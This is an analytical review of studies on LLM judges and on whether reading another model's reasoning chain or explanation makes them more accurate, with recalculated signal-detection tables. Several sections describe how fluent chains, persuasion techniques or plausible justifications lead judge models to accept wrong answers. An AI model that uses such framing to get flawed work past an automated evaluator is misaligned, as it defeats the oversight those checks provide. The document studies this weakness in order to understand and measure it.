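The statements give the judge several ways to do this. The extraction instruction covers all sentences that support or oppose each option, so it does not exclude one such as "I think the best answer is B". The number of statements could also reveal R1's preference. If the list has five statements for "accomplished", three for "relieved" and one for "proud", a judge could rank all three options just by counting. Length could reveal the preference too, because a model tends to write more about the options it takes seriously.

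A judge that copies a better-informed model's opinion will be right more often, because that opinion is evidence. But if copying explains the improvement, the improvement measures the quality of R1's opinion rather than its explanations. Someone who wanted a ranking close to people's could then ask R1 directly.

The obvious check is to compare the judge's tau with R1's own, but *Threading the Needle* does not report R1's ranking, even in its appendices. The appendices also include no condition that equalises the number or length of the statements, and none that gives the judge R1's conclusion without the reasons.

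The closest substitute is the condition in which R1 wrote arguments for every option. R1's knowledge is the same, but its preference is much harder to see because it defends each option in turn. These arguments barely helped the Qwen judge on VariErr NLI and made it worse on Social IQa. They lowered the Llama judge's tau on VariErr NLI from 0.41 to 0.15, and arguments from the three other models tested lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.27. These results are what one would expect if the benefit came from R1's preference. The Llama judge's drop also suggests that it is easily persuaded, since competent arguments for implausible labels removed most of the agreement it had reached without help.

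Chen and colleagues interpret the same result differently, arguing that chains contain better explanations because the model compares the options as it writes, whereas a model told to defend an implausible option has to invent reasons. Both accounts predict that arguments for every option will help less than chains, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

The result for whole chains is harder to explain by copying. A whole chain contains R1's conclusion and everything in the extracted statements, yet it left the Qwen judge's tau almost unchanged. A judge that only looked for R1's answer should have found it there. Perhaps a 7B model has trouble following a long text whose favored option changes several times, and needs the lists to identify the option with the most support. Sorting the statements by option makes the reasons easier to use, but also easier to count.

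An average tau also doesn't show what the judge does when R1's ranking is further from people's than the judge's own. A judge that learns from reasons should follow R1 less often on those items than on the rest, while one that copies will follow it equally often on both. Copying will still raise the average if R1's rankings are usually closer to people's than the judge's. Checking this requires R1's ranking for each item.

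### Passing chains from one model to another

Chen, Hu and colleagues (January 2026) tested more directly what a chain of thought transmits. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they had seven open reasoning models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, write chains for ChaosNLI items. They then gave each model the chains from all seven, including its own, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers. Each model continued from the chain as if it had written the chain itself.

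For each dataset this produces a table with seven rows for the reading models and seven columns for the models that wrote the chains. Each cell contains one score for the whole dataset. The source of the chain explains all the variation if scores differ only between columns, and the reading model explains all of it if they differ only between rows. Analysis of variance divides the total variation into a share for the chain's source, a share for the reading model, and a remainder that their separate effects do not explain.

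The researchers applied this to three scores. Accuracy depends only on the model's first choice. Spearman's rho compares the model's whole ranking with people's and, like tau, runs from −1 to 1. Jensen–Shannon distance compares the model's probability for each label with the share of people who chose it. The table gives the results for the two datasets with three labels, MNLI and SNLI.

| Dataset and score | Explained by the chain's source | Explained by the reading model | Remainder |
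|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MNLI, ranking | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |
| MNLI, distance from human shares | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| SNLI, accuracy | 98.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| SNLI, ranking | 3.3% | 81.7% | 15.0% |
| SNLI, distance from human shares | 22.2% | 67.7% | 10.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the reading model explains over 80% of the variation in ranking, which is true of SNLI but not of MNLI. Its share is still much larger for ranking than for accuracy. A model that reads another model's chain almost always adopts the chain's first choice, but mostly keeps its own tendencies when it orders the remaining options. The third dataset has only two options, so the first choice determines the whole ranking, and the chain's source explains 99.4% of the variation in both accuracy and ranking.

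These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. After reading their own chains, the seven models' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 61% to 69%. The chain's source explains 99% of that eight-point spread, not 99% of the models' ability.

The analysis also compares chains only with one another, not with having no chain. If all seven sources changed the ranking by the same amount, the chain's source would explain none of the variation, even though reading a chain made a difference. Something like this happened with the distance from human shares, which fell in nearly all the pairings on MNLI, whichever model had written the chain. The low percentages mean that it matters little whose chain a model reads, but reading a chain may still affect how the model divides its probabilities.

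The chains did not reliably improve the first choice either. On MNLI, accuracy fell for five of the seven models after they reasoned, including Seed-OSS-36B, which dropped from 70.5% to 61.4%. Six of the seven still moved closer to the human shares, so a model can match people better overall while choosing the correct label less often.

To find out when a chain takes effect, the researchers cut each one into ten parts and asked the readers for an answer after each part. Halfway through the MNLI chains, the source explained 4% of the variation in accuracy. It explained 65% after nine-tenths and 99.5% after the last tenth. On SNLI, the final tenth raised the share from 44% to 99%. The researchers attribute the jump to the way chains end, often with a sentence such as "Therefore, A is correct". The timing suggests that the readers were largely adopting the chain's stated conclusion, but the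 researchers did not test this by removing the final sentences, so the last part of the reasoning may also have contributed.

This makes it more plausible that, in the 2025 results, the Qwen judge only copied some better first choices from R1's statements and learned nothing about how people divide over the other options. With three options, swapping the top two in a ranking changes the order of one pair out of three, which changes tau for that item by two-thirds. If R1's statements had only moved people's favourite from second place to first on about one item in six, they would have produced gains close to the judge's actual gains of 0.11 on VariErr NLI and 0.10 on Social IQa. *Threading the Needle* reports agreement only for whole rankings, so it cannot rule this out.

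The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. The 2026 readers were reasoning models several times larger than the 2025 judges, and they continued from a whole chain as though it were their own. The 2025 judges read extracts sorted by option, and whole chains hardly helped the Qwen judge. A judge may learn more about second and third choices from statements listed under every option than from a chain that ends in a single answer. If so, the gains should remain when the rankings are compared without the first choice. That comparison needs no new experiment, because the judges' rankings and the human ones already exist.

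## Does seeing the answering model's reasoning make a judge more accurate?

A model that continues from another model's reasoning chain almost always adopts the chain's first choice. A judge should be more critical, because it has to decide whether that choice is right. Tu and colleagues compared the verdicts of ten judges with and without the chain. With it, weak judges accepted more answers, including many more wrong ones, while strong judges often became more selective and sometimes more accurate. But from their figures, it seems that the strong judges' best result came mainly from being stricter, and that a better-written chain misled them too.

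### The experiment

The questions came from four collections, with 500 from each. Natural Questions has questions about single facts, and HotpotQA has questions whose answers combine several facts. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 competition problems. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B wrote the chains and the answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

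Tu and colleagues classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges because of their size and their own accuracy on Natural Questions. The seven weak judges were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM-4 families. All ten date from 2024 or 2025.

The judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, so they had to rely on their existing knowledge or the contents of the chain. The verdict "uncertain" also covers both wrong answers and answers the judge can't assess, so a chain full of expressions of doubt could lead a judge to reject an answer out of uncertainty alone.

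When asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B starts its reasoning by placing the song on the wrong album, then builds a consistent story around a fan called Amanda Kessel. The reference answer is Lisa Stelly. Tu and colleagues argue that weak judges wrongly accept reasoning like this because the later steps fit together even though an early one is false.

### Natural Questions, recalculated

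Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions were correct. When Qwen3-8B also judged those answers, seeing the reasoning behind them lowered its agreement with the truth from 58.2% to 33.2%. When Claude was the judge, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement from 75.8% to 84.0%.

The paper reports each kind of mistake as a share of all 500 answers. Its "overconfidence" figure for Claude without the chain is 22.0%, so Claude accepted 110 wrong answers. There were 384 wrong answers, so Claude's acceptance rate for wrong answers was 110 ÷ 384, or 29%. The acceptance rates and d' values in the next table are similar calculations and do not appear in the paper. Each cell gives the figure without the chain, then with it.

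| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 33% | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% → 36% | 50% → 81% | 84% → 94% | 1.01 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% → 37% | 75% → 80% | 95% → 94% | 0.96 → 0.69 |
| Llama3-8B | 39% → 28% | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% | 0.53 → 0.40 |
| Llama3-70B | 54% → 41% | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
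| GLM4-32B | 52% → 36% | 61% → 83% | 97% → 99% | 1.53 → 1.41 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 79% → 53% | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 74% | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63% → 76% | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% → 84% | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Reading the chains did not raise any judge's d'. After reading them, Claude accepted 81 fewer wrong answers but also 40 fewer right ones. This change improves the score on a test with more than three wrong answers for every right one, but with equal numbers of each, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

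Claude's whole gain could have come from becoming stricter. Its criterion, c, rose from about −0.37 to 0.64. If Claude had kept its original d' of 1.88 and adopted the stricter criterion, it would have been right about 87% of the time, more than it achieved with the chains. An instruction to say "certain" less often might have worked at least as well, though nobody has tried this on these questions. The evidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 used the chains well is stronger. It also became stricter, but its d' hardly changed, and its accuracy on an equal mix of right and wrong answers would have risen from 73% to 76%.

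The individual changes in d' are uncertain because there were only 116 right answers. The margin of error on Claude's fall of 0.29, for example, is roughly ±0.4. All ten judges also saw the same answers, so their ten falls are not independent evidence. The figures also depend on the assumption of equal spreads. With a slope of 0.65, which is within the range Cacioli found, Qwen3-8B would have become more lenient without losing discriminability, and Claude's loss would be larger than the table shows. GLM4-Z1-32B's loss is harder to attribute to leniency alone, since that would require a slope of about 0.36.

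Whatever the slope, weak judges accepted many more wrong answers after reading the chains, but few or no more right ones. Llama3-70B accepted 63 more wrong answers and no more right answers in total. Qwen3-8B accepted 138 more wrong answers and 13 more right ones.

The labels "weak" and "strong" also need care. Without the chains, the two GLM judges separated right from wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 did, and GLM4-Z1-32B gave the correct verdict more often than any other judge, including Claude. But the chains made both GLM judges more lenient and DeepSeek-V3.1 stricter. A judge's performance without the chains evidently doesn't predict how the chains will affect its verdicts. With only three strong judges, the experiment can't show which difference between the models does predict this.

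On HotpotQA, seeing the chain made DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o stricter but not more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 62% of the right answers without the chain and 32% with it. Its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 76.8%, even though nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which should favor a stricter judge. Several of Claude's figures for this comparison are identical to Llama3-8B's, apparently because of a copying error, so that row is unusable.

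A strict judge will tend to reject correct answers with flawed reasoning, and such answers can be common. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on synthetic mathematics problems in which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid reasoning. A strict judge can also find fault with sound reasoning. In *C2-Faith* (2026), where three judges looked for faulty steps in reasoning chains, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most planted errors (94.7%) but also flagged 29.6% of the sound steps. The other two judges, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, flagged 10.4% and 11.4% of the sound steps.

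### Why mathematics seemed to improve

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B accepted almost every answer after seeing the same chains. It accepted 469 of the 470 right answers and 26 of the 30 wrong ones, compared with 12 wrong ones before it saw the chains. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%.

GSM8K could not reveal much harm because so few of the answers being judged were wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a judge's overall acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. That limit is 6 points on GSM8K and 76.8 on Natural Questions. Even on GSM8K, the limit is high when most answers are wrong. When Zhou stopped a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from writing out its reasoning, only 21% of its GSM8K answers were correct, but the model accepted 72% of its answers when acting as its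 own judge.

The chains may still have given the judges some real help. With them, Qwen3-8B accepted 111 right answers that it had previously rejected, and it is plausible that they would help a judge that has no chance to do the arithmetic itself. Its d' rose from about 1.0 to 1.7. That increase depends on very few answers, though, because greater leniency alone would have raised its acceptance of right answers to about 98%, just eight answers fewer than it actually accepted.

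Claude's agreement on GSM8K rose only four points, from 66% to 70%, but far more of its verdicts changed. After seeing the chains, it rejected right answers that it had previously accepted in 14% of all cases, and accepted right answers that it had previously rejected in about 18%. Some of these changes may be random, since the researchers used a setting that lets a model's replies vary between runs.

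For a fairer test, Tu and colleagues took 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. Five of the six judges they tried became less accurate with the chains:

| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68% → 58% | 53% → 84% | 89% → 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% → 56% | 34% → 87% | 94% → 100% |
| Llama3-8B | 53% → 64% | 74% → 70% | 80% → 97% |
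| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59% → 56% | 83% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 96% → 90% | 1% → 9% | 93% → 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% → 62% | 70% → 54% | 97% → 79% |

Accuracy fell by two or three answers for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude, but it fell a great deal for both Qwen judges. Only Llama3-8B, the weakest judge on Natural Questions, improved. It accepted more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones, as a judge should when a rationale is informative.

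On the full MATH-500 set, the paper reports that Claude's agreement rose from 77.8% to 89.4%. But the error rates in the same row imply a fall from 89.4% to 77.8%, so the two figures are probably swapped.

### Other answering models and other samples

Claude's gain on Natural Questions did not recur when larger Qwen3 models wrote the answers and chains. With Qwen3-14B, its agreement was 77.2% both with and without the reasoning. With Qwen3-32B, it fell from 73.0% to 70.4%. Claude accepted only 14% and 12% of these answers without the chain, so becoming stricter could do little to improve its agreement. It is unclear why the same judge had accepted 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers. The difference seems too large to come from the answers alone, and it makes the 8-point gain look even less reliable.

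The weak judges' losses also vary. Qwen3-8B lost 25 points when judging its own answers, 19 when judging Qwen3-14B's and 13 when judging Qwen3-32B's. In another part of the study, which used a different and apparently larger sample of Natural Questions, its agreement when judging its own answers was 63.4% without the chains and 63.3% with them. More of the answers in that sample were correct (36.6%), but this doesn't explain the difference, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about 6 points, compared with 36 in the main experiment. The size of the effect on weak judges is therefore less certain than its direction.

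That larger sample came from an experiment on self-judging, in which a model answered a question and then judged its answer in the same reply. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when self-judging. As a separate judge, it accepted 61.7% with the chain and 53.7% without it. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, accepting 71.5% when self-judging, 70.9% as a separate judge with the chain and 60.2% without it. Tu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning has much the same effect whether or not the judge knows that it wrote the answer. Qwen3-32B fits that conclusion less well, since it accepted 79.5% when self-judging but 83.9% as a separate judge with the chain and 85.1% without it.

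### Chains from a stronger model

The strong judges were no longer selective when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. On Natural Questions, where 46.4% of its answers were correct, seeing its reasoning chains lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 51.6%. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the chains and 87% with them. When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged its own answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 18% to 94%.

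Claude was swayed less than the others but still did badly. It accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, and its acceptance of right answers fell from 92% to 78%. A shift toward leniency or strictness alone would have moved both rates in the same direction. Claude's d' dropped from about 2.6 to 0.4, so it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Variation in Verification*, where judges always saw the full solution and reasoned before giving a verdict. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The weaker model's solutions more often contained obvious faults, such as contradictions, while the stronger model tended to make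 an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

A stronger model might also just make more believable mistakes. Zhou and colleagues could not rule this out because they never tested the judge without the reasoning, but Tu and colleagues ran that test. When GPT-4o saw only the answers, it rejected 83% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers and 70% of Qwen3-8B's. DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers were therefore no harder to recognise, so the reasoning chains must have made GPT-4o accept them.

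This result matters more for current practice than the difference between weak and strong judges, because developers usually want to evaluate their best models. But it comes from one answering model and only six of the ten judges.

### Inserting irrelevant sentences

To find out what in a reasoning chain persuades a judge, Tu and colleagues added four sentences of general knowledge to the start or end of Qwen3-8B's chains on Natural Questions. One sentence, for example, said that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions they made some of the facts false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. The table gives the share of all answers that each judge accepted. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

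| Judge | No chain | Original chain | True sentences at start | True sentences at end | False sentences at start | False sentences at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

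True but irrelevant sentences at the start of a reasoning chain cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%. Such sentences had a much smaller effect on most judges when they came at the end. Tu and colleagues infer that a chain's natural fluency helps persuade judges, and that an odd beginning makes a judge distrust everything after it.

This test doesn't isolate fluency. The added sentences are themselves fluent, and the original reasoning is unchanged, but the additions make the text longer and less relevant and change the impression it gives of the model that wrote it. A model that starts talking about the boiling point of water when asked about a pop song may be malfunctioning, so a sensible reader might trust its answer less. A test would isolate fluency better if it kept the argument the same and made only its wording clumsier.

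The overall acceptance rate also can't show whether the judges became better or worse. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of all answers, so even if all of those were right, it accepted only 41% of the right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0%, so it must have rejected nearly every right answer. The sentences at the start returned Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate to roughly what it was without any chain, but the model may have accepted different answers.

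GPT-4o's acceptance didn't change steadily with the number of false sentences at the start. It fell from 18.4% to 13.4%, 8.6% and 7.8% as the sentences became more false, then rose to 23.4% for the version labelled entirely wrong. As printed in the appendix, that version restores a true statement about the Pacific Ocean that the previous version had made false. The labels therefore don't match the number of errors, so the series is poor evidence about how judges respond to falsehood.

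*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) used a cleaner design on a related task, in which models debate a question and may change their answers. The researchers showed GPT-4o the same wrong answer with different supporting text. GPT-4o adopted it in 64.4% of cases when it saw the answer alone, 78.2% when the answer came with reasoning that gave no real grounds for it, and 87.0% when it came with wrong reasoning specific to the question. More than half of the total increase came from text that only resembled an argument. The researchers had chosen cases in which GPT-4o was easily swayed, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

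### Newer judges

Experiments from later in 2026, with newer judges and other tasks, show a more mixed pattern than weak judges becoming lenient and strong ones strict. Cai and colleagues found that adding plausible explanations to answers about images lowered the rate at which open models rejected wrong answers by about 20 points on average. The rate fell by less for most proprietary models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given the explanations.

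In the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, the weaker judges became strict. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, the most detailed account of the assistant's checks lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's acceptance of correct recommendations from 42% to 4%. Acceptance fell from 78% to 70% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74% to 63% for Claude Opus 4.7, changes too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations were scripts with a claim for each requirement, and some judges treated a claim as false if the reviews did not confirm it. A judge's response apparently depends on both its capability and what it can check.

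Some evidence favours showing the reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a web-browsing agent has completed its task. Removing the agents' original reasoning lowered many judges' acceptance of successful attempts, by up to 13 points, and lowered their F1 scores. The reasoning may well be informative, since it can explain why an agent clicked on something. But F1 does not count correct rejections of failed attempts, so a judge can also score higher just by becoming more lenient.

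*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests how newer judges go wrong. Its judges assessed solutions to ARC puzzles, in which a solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong solution, it adopted the answering model's rule and repeated the model's worked examples without testing the rule on the new grid.

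Having the judge reason more does not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of the largest GPT-5.4 model improved its score for confirming correct facts from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowered its score for rejecting incorrect ones from 0.64 to 0.61. In Zhou's study, the mathematics judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging.

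## Can a plausible explanation override evidence the judge can see?

Tu and colleagues' judges often could not check a reasoning chain against the facts. A judge that assesses answers about an image is better placed to check them, because it also receives the image. Yet Cai and colleagues found that 14 such judges accepted, on average, 58% of wrong answers without an explanation and 70% with a short justification. They also accepted more right answers with the justification.

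### When should text outweigh an image?

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compares vision-language models, which take both images and text, with an ideal observer that combines independent pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule. By that standard, a clear document should outweigh an image the model can barely make out, but a document that merely asserts the opposite should not outweigh a clear image.

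Suppose a judge sees an image well enough to put the odds at 9 to 1 against an answer. An explanation would have to be nine times as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one just to bring the judge to even odds. If the judge can hardly read the image and starts near even odds, a much weaker explanation can change the verdict. So a changed verdict is worrying only to the extent that the judge could see the answer was wrong.

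### The JUPE benchmark

Cai and colleagues' benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), keeps the image, question and answer fixed and changes only the explanation. The researchers sampled about 300 questions from each of six existing datasets, which cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. They dropped questions that GPT-5.4 answered incorrectly with extended thinking, and those it flagged for a poor image, an ambiguous question or a wrong official answer.

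They drew a main set of 180 questions from the rest. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini answered these, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. They also chose 70 easy questions that nearly all the screening models had solved, and told GPT-5.4 mini to invent a plausible but clearly wrong answer to each, with supporting reasoning.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations as well, most of them 80 to 100 words long. For the main set, judges saw each answer in these conditions:

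- **No explanation.**
- **Reasoning chain**, written together with the answer.
- **Plain justification**, written afterwards by the model with the image in view. Its instructions were to explain "why this is the answer" and not to invent visual details.
- **Persuasion**, in which the model rewrote the chain using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement. It did this once with the image and once without, which gives 82 versions per question.
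- **Vacuous text**, a fixed paragraph about "key visual elements" that names none.
- **Mismatched text**, a chain from another question in the same domain.

In one chart question, the answer is that Ethiopia has the second-lowest GDP per person. The plain justification cites Pakistan's line at the bottom right and Ethiopia's just above it. The mismatched text describes a rise in Tajikistan's share of a disease burden between 2000 and 2009.

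GPT-5.4 mini defended every answer, right or wrong, so only the content of a defence could justify a change of verdict.

### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a reasoning chain and 12.5 with persuasion. For right answers, it fell by 10.7, 11.6 and 10.7 points, respectively. The table shows each judge's acceptance rates, converted from rejection rates, without an explanation and with a plain justification.

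| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% → 67% | 94% → 93% | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59% → 65% | 87% → 90% | −0.17 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 32% | 90% → 89% | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% → 73% | 90% → 92% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% → 86% | 93% → 95% | −0.19 | +0.03 |
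| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% → 61% | 77% → 83% | +0.04 | +0.50 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 67% → 72% | 77% → 88% | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58% → 90% | 81% → 95% | −0.92 | −0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33% → 73% | 39% → 76% | −1.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59% → 82% | 79% → 95% | −0.77 | +0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56% → 74% | 73% → 90% | −0.60 | +0.22 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 45% → 61% | 54% → 64% | −0.35 | −0.15 |
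| Gemma 3-12B | 53% → 78% | 71% → 89% | −0.69 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 59% → 70% | 67% → 82% | −0.39 | +0.21 |
| **Mean** | **58% → 70%** | **77% → 87%** | **−0.39** | **+0.04** |

The mean criterion, c, fell by 0.39 with justifications, 0.45 with chains and 0.39 with persuasion. Mean discriminability, d', rose slightly in all three conditions, but the 95% interval for justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the true change could be a small loss or a moderate gain. Cai and colleagues call the shift "plausibility capture", meaning that coherent text supporting an answer lowers the judge's bar for accepting it.

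Calculating d' assumes a slope of 1. If the slope were 0.65, as in some of Cacioli's tests, leniency alone would have raised acceptance of right answers to about 83%, based on the average rates. Acceptance reached 87%, so the explanations may have helped the judges a little.

Overall accuracy shows little of this. It fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges' gains on right answers offset much of their losses on wrong ones. Gemma 3-27B's overall accuracy rose by 2 to 7 points, although the rate at which it accepted wrong answers also rose, by 8 to 10 points.

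The average also depends heavily on the choice of judges, and would have been much smaller with more proprietary ones. With plain justifications, the rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 21 points for the eight open judges but only 1.5 points for the six proprietary ones. With reasoning chains, the proprietary judges' rate rose by 4.6 points.

When answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" came with a plausible explanation, the judge accepted 36% to 39% of them and called 23% "definitely correct". Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because the researchers shuffled the order of the four labels and some judges' replies vary between runs. As a rough estimate of how many, judges accepted 10% of the same answers when they came with vacuous text, and called 7% "definitely correct".

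Some judges also became more confident in the answers on average, contrary to Bayes' rule. For six of the open judges, the researchers converted the four labels to a scale from 0 to 100%. Across the whole main set, the average rating rose from about 62% to 76% with plain justifications. Only 47% of the answers were right, so the judges were already too generous before they read the justifications.

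### What in the explanation moves the judge?

Adding text does not by itself make judges more lenient. Vacuous text made them slightly stricter (c rose by 0.08), and mismatched text, which concerned something else, made all 14 much stricter (c rose by 0.95 on average). Although they were told to assess the final answer, judges given mismatched text accepted only 46% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. Judges apparently treat the fit between explanation and answer as evidence about the answer, much as Tu and colleagues' judges did when a chain began with irrelevant facts.

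The controls are therefore consistent with Cai and colleagues' view that support specific to the question drives the leniency. But human raters scored the vacuous text 3.2 out of 5 for readability and the plausible explanations 4.8, so clumsy prose may partly explain why the judge was less lenient with the vacuous text.

Persuasive language had no measurable added effect. Raters scored the 41 techniques for rhetoric on a five-point scale, and the scores ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0, all above those of the chains and plain justifications. The scores had zero correlation with how much each technique lowered rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated most rhetorical, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, rated least, lowered it by 14.4.

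The judges also disagreed about which techniques worked best. Giving the rewriting model the image made almost no difference, although the text it rewrote already described the image.

The result shows that a coherent argument can make a judge more lenient without rhetoric, so a filter for manipulative language would miss most of the problem. It doesn't show that rhetoric is harmless by itself, because every persuasive version kept the evidence from the original chain and no technique averaged more than 3 on the scale.

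### Do judges accept answers they could tell are wrong?

On their own, the judges correctly answered only 52% of the questions in the main set, so many of their mistakes there could come from failing to read the image. The 70 easy questions with planted wrong answers are a better test, because the judges could answer 93% of them. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without explanations and 77% with persuasive ones, and 11 of the 14 judges rejected fewer when given the persuasive explanations.

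Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection of wrong answers still fell by 6.2 points, so its drop can't come from questions it couldn't answer. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% correctly, and its rejection of wrong answers fell by 7.2 points. The judges' combined results can't show this on their own, because a drop of seven points could in principle come entirely from the 7% of questions they couldn't answer.

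The judges accepted 16% of the planted answers with no explanation, so a good part of the gap between answering and judging has another cause. This set also contains no right answers, so it can't show whether the judges became more lenient overall or somewhat less able to tell right from wrong.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges item by item. They took correct responses about images and changed a visual detail in each, such as a colour, count or position, while leaving the reasoning intact. They then tested whether a judge preferred the original to the altered version, and separately asked the judge about the image directly.

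Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the original response over the altered one in 30.5% of comparisons, and in more than half of these failures it had answered the direct question correctly. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, failed in 23.5% of comparisons, and in 60% of these failures it had answered the direct question correctly. Both judges were more likely to miss a visual mistake when the altered response's reasoning looked sound, so they seem to have relied on bad reasoning to spot a bad answer.

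Extra detail in an answer can have a similar effect without any separate explanation. In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly says that the photograph doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although when asked the question directly, it replied that the name could not be determined.

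The researchers had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative one. Across the judges in the study, the gap between these two rates ranged from about 41 to 59 points. GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points when the answers were similar in length, so length accounts for only part of it.

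However, these judges were partly following their instructions, which, as is standard, asked for depth and level of detail as well as accuracy. A judge that gives detail some weight will do worse on pairs where the detailed answer is wrong. But 26% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o let detail outweigh accuracy much more often than the human raters did.

Such errors may arise even after a model has captured the evidence. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that vision-language models had captured the visual information even when their answers followed the usual association, as when a model calls a blue banana yellow. The models were answering questions, not judging, so it is unclear whether the same holds for a judge that reads an explanation.

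### How much does the image still count?

Cai and colleagues also gave 11 of their judges a blank image in place of the real one. These are the average acceptance rates:

| Condition | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image, no explanation | 57% | 74% | 17 |
| Real image, plain justification | 74% | 87% | 13 |
| Blank image, no explanation | 40% | 46% | 6 |
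| Blank image, plain justification | 63% | 70% | 7 |

The image clearly helped, since removing it lowered d' in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, including those with explanations. Justifications also raised acceptance of wrong answers more when the image was blank (by 23 points) than when it was real (by 17). An ideal observer would also be swayed more without the image, but it would not grow so confident because of text that was about as favourable to wrong answers as to right ones.

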